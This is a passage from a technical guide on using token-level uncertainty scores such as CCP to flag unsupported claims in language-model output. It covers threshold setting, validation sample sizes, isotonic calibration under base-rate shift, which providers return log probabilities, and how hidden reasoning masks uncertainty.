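| Looser threshold | 1.2 to 6.9 | 5.8 to 33 |
| Flag everything | above 6.9 | above 33 |

If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the looser threshold is better at a base rate of 20% and the stricter one at 5%. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, as it might be for a drug dose, someone should check every claim at either base rate. CCP could still help decide which claims to check first.

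A real score has many more than two possible thresholds. With labelled claims, one can add up the errors at each threshold, weighted by their seriousness, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The weights will be rough guesses, so it's worth checking whether doubling or halving their ratio changes the chosen threshold much.

### Setting the threshold and checking it again

Setting the threshold requires a separate validation set of labelled claims. These should come from the same model, subject and kind of prompt as the claims the tool will check in use, and the same program should split the text into claims. A threshold for claim probability, for instance, doesn't carry over to longer claims, because the score rises with every token.

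The set also needs to be fairly large. Suppose someone labels 500 claims, 5% of which are unsupported. With 475 supported claims, a measured false positive rate of 10% is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But with only 25 unsupported claims, a measured recall of 48% could be off by 20 points either way. Reducing that margin to 10 points requires about 1,900 claims, or five and a half hours of labeling for one person at the speed of the annotators in *MUCH*. The margins are wider if many of the claims come from the same answers.

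Labelling extra claims from difficult subjects, where errors are more common, can save time. The base rate of errors in the labelled set will then be too high, so the base rate in the cost formula should come from a random sample of ordinary use. Recall and the false positive rate may also differ on difficult subjects, so the chosen threshold may be less suitable for ordinary use.

The threshold needs to be checked again for each new model, even one that looks similar to the previous version. Instruction tuning, for example, seems to raise the probability a model assigns to its errors, so a threshold set on the base version would miss many of the tuned version's errors.

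The provider can change the model without any action by the user. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. If an application calls a model by such a name, its threshold is likely to go out of date. Using a fixed version avoids this until the provider withdraws that version.

Tracking the share of claims that a tool flags gives an early warning of change without requiring labels. The looser CCP threshold would flag 17.6% of claims at a base rate of 20% and 11.9% at 5%. A drop from the first share to the second may mean that the error rate has fallen or that the model has become more confident. Labelling a sample of claims can show which happened. The sample should include unflagged claims, since flagged claims only reveal precision. Unflagged errors can be rare, though. At a 5% base rate, about 3%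 of unflagged claims would be unsupported, so a sample of 200 unflagged claims would contain about six errors.

### Highlighting claims that share tokens

A threshold determines which claims to flag, but the reader sees highlighted words. Fadeeva and colleagues leave a word unhighlighted if it also belongs to an unflagged claim. This works well for "She was born on August 16, 1958, in Bay City, Michigan". If only the birthplace is doubtful, the place is highlighted but "She was born" is not.

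The same rule can hide a flagged claim completely. Suppose the splitting model produces a short claim and a longer one that contains all of the short claim's tokens. If claims are scored by perplexity, the longer claim's extra words may be predictable enough to bring its score below the threshold while the short claim's score stays above it. Every token of the flagged short claim then also belongs to an unflagged claim, so the system highlights none of them.

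If the score is claim probability, CCP or maximum entropy, a single unflagged claim can't contain all the tokens of a flagged one, because extra tokens never lower those scores. But several unflagged claims could together cover all the flagged claim's tokens.

Highlighting every token of every flagged claim avoids the problem but also marks some words that are fine. Listing the flagged claims beside the text is another option. The rule-based pieces in *MUCH* don't overlap, so a tool that uses them doesn't need a rule for overlaps. Whatever the rule, it makes sense to measure recall on what the reader sees and to count a flagged claim with no highlight as a miss.

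### Turning scores into probabilities

Calibration uses labelled claims to replace an uncertainty score with an estimate of the chance that the claim is unsupported. A calibrated probability $p$ makes the cost decision simple, because flagging is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the tool should flag every claim with a probability above 20%.

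Isotonic regression is a good way to calibrate a score. Among functions that never decrease as the score rises, it finds the one that fits the labels with the least squared error. The method sorts the claims from lowest to highest score and gives each unsupported claim an initial estimate of 1 and each supported claim 0. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their average. It repeats this until the estimates never decrease.

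Take the ten claims from the section on ROC-AUC, where the unsupported ones were at ranks 1, 3 and 7:

| Ranks | Unsupported | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 2–3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 4–7 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 8–10 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The estimates never reverse the order of two claims, but they do create ties, which raise ROC-AUC from 0.762 to 0.857 on these ten claims. This happens because the regression used the labels to decide which claims to tie, not because the score became better at finding errors. Areas under the curve therefore have to be computed on claims that weren't used in the fitting. Ten claims are also far too few for calibration, as the estimates of 1 and 0 show.

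Vashurin and colleagues use centred isotonic regression, which removes most of the ties. It places each group's estimate at the group's average score and joins these points with straight lines. If the ten scores run from 0.95 down to 0.05 in equal steps, the claims at ranks 4 and 5 get 0.38 and 0.29 instead of 0.25 each. The line rises from the first point to the last, so a higher score gets a higher probability there. Ties can remain only among the very highest and very lowest scores.

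Splitting the scores into bins and using each bin's error rate is simpler than isotonic regression, but it can change the ranking, since a bin with higher scores may happen to contain fewer errors. Vashurin and colleagues tested both methods on whole outputs. Both gave better-calibrated confidence than simply rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, and isotonic regression ranked outputs about as well as the raw scores did. Their fitting and test data came from the same collections, so the experiment doesn't show how well the calibration works on a new kind of text.

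It probably works badly if the base rate is different. Suppose the scores within each class keep the same distribution while the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The correct probability $p'$ is then given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a claim has a 55% probability of being unsupported when the base rate is 20%, that probability falls to only about 20% when the base rate is 5%. A change in the base rate therefore makes the displayed percentages wrong, though the claims stay in the same order. A tool that shows percentages needs checking more often than one that only shows the most doubtful claims first.

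### Which providers return token probabilities

All these steps require access to the token probabilities. With the large commercial providers, that access is poor in late 2026, and mostly worse for the newer models:

| Models | Token probabilities | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 on request |
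| Gemini 3 models | No | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Up to 20 on request |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No, the request has no effect | – |

The rows on GPT-6 follow OpenAI's guide and changelog.

Within about a year, Google went from offering log probabilities for Gemini to leaving them out of newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature in July 2025 for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and LangChain's reference lists a range of 1 to 20 candidates. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer on Google's forum, J_Kvt, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply in the thread called this the intended behaviour for all 3.X models.

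Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its guide for developers who use OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as "ignored" for Claude. An application that switches to Claude through OpenAI's SDK would therefore receive text without confidence scores, and no error message would indicate that they were missing.

Models don't always return as many alternatives as the documentation says they can. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got five alternatives from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for any request above one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4-mini. In a second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that the probability field was empty when the model had to write its answer in a fixed JSON format. These are individual users' reports about older models, and OpenAI may have fixed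 the faults, but they are still a good reason to test the exact request a tool will send and to make the tool stop if the field is empty.

The number of alternative tokens available limits which scores a tool can use. Without any, it can't use entropy or CCP. Twenty are enough for both, but Kernel Token Contradiction uses 24. Using 20 instead would probably make little difference, though the researchers didn't test this.

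### What hidden reasoning does to the scores

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and providers often hide it. This is a problem for token scores even where the provider returns the answer's probabilities. If $r$ is the reasoning, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid r, x)$$

The interface can return only $P(y \mid r, x)$, the probability of the answer after one chain of reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning gives someone's birth year as 1958 in 60% of runs and 1959 in the other 40%, and the model then copies that year into the answer with a probability of 0.99. Claim probability would be close to 1 for either year, because the uncertainty is in which year the reasoning reaches, and the answer's token probabilities don't reflect that. CCP and entropy can't recover this uncertainty either, because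 the other year has almost no probability left by the time the model writes the answer.

There is little direct evidence on how much this matters, apart from the poor result for Gemini 2.5 Pro described earlier. None of the CCP tests used a reasoning model.

Repeated sampling, here running the whole request several times, would reveal the split between 1958 and 1959, but it requires generating extra text. With an open-weight model, one could also score the reasoning tokens. It would be hard to find where the model settled on the year, though, since the reasoning may mention several candidates and return to them.

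Turning reasoning off, where the provider allows it, makes the uncertainty show up again in the answer's tokens. It may also produce more errors, particularly on questions that take several steps. The fair comparison is between the errors that remain after flagging with reasoning off and the errors in unflagged answers with reasoning on. If reasoning removes more errors than the flags would catch, it isn't worth turning off to get the token scores.
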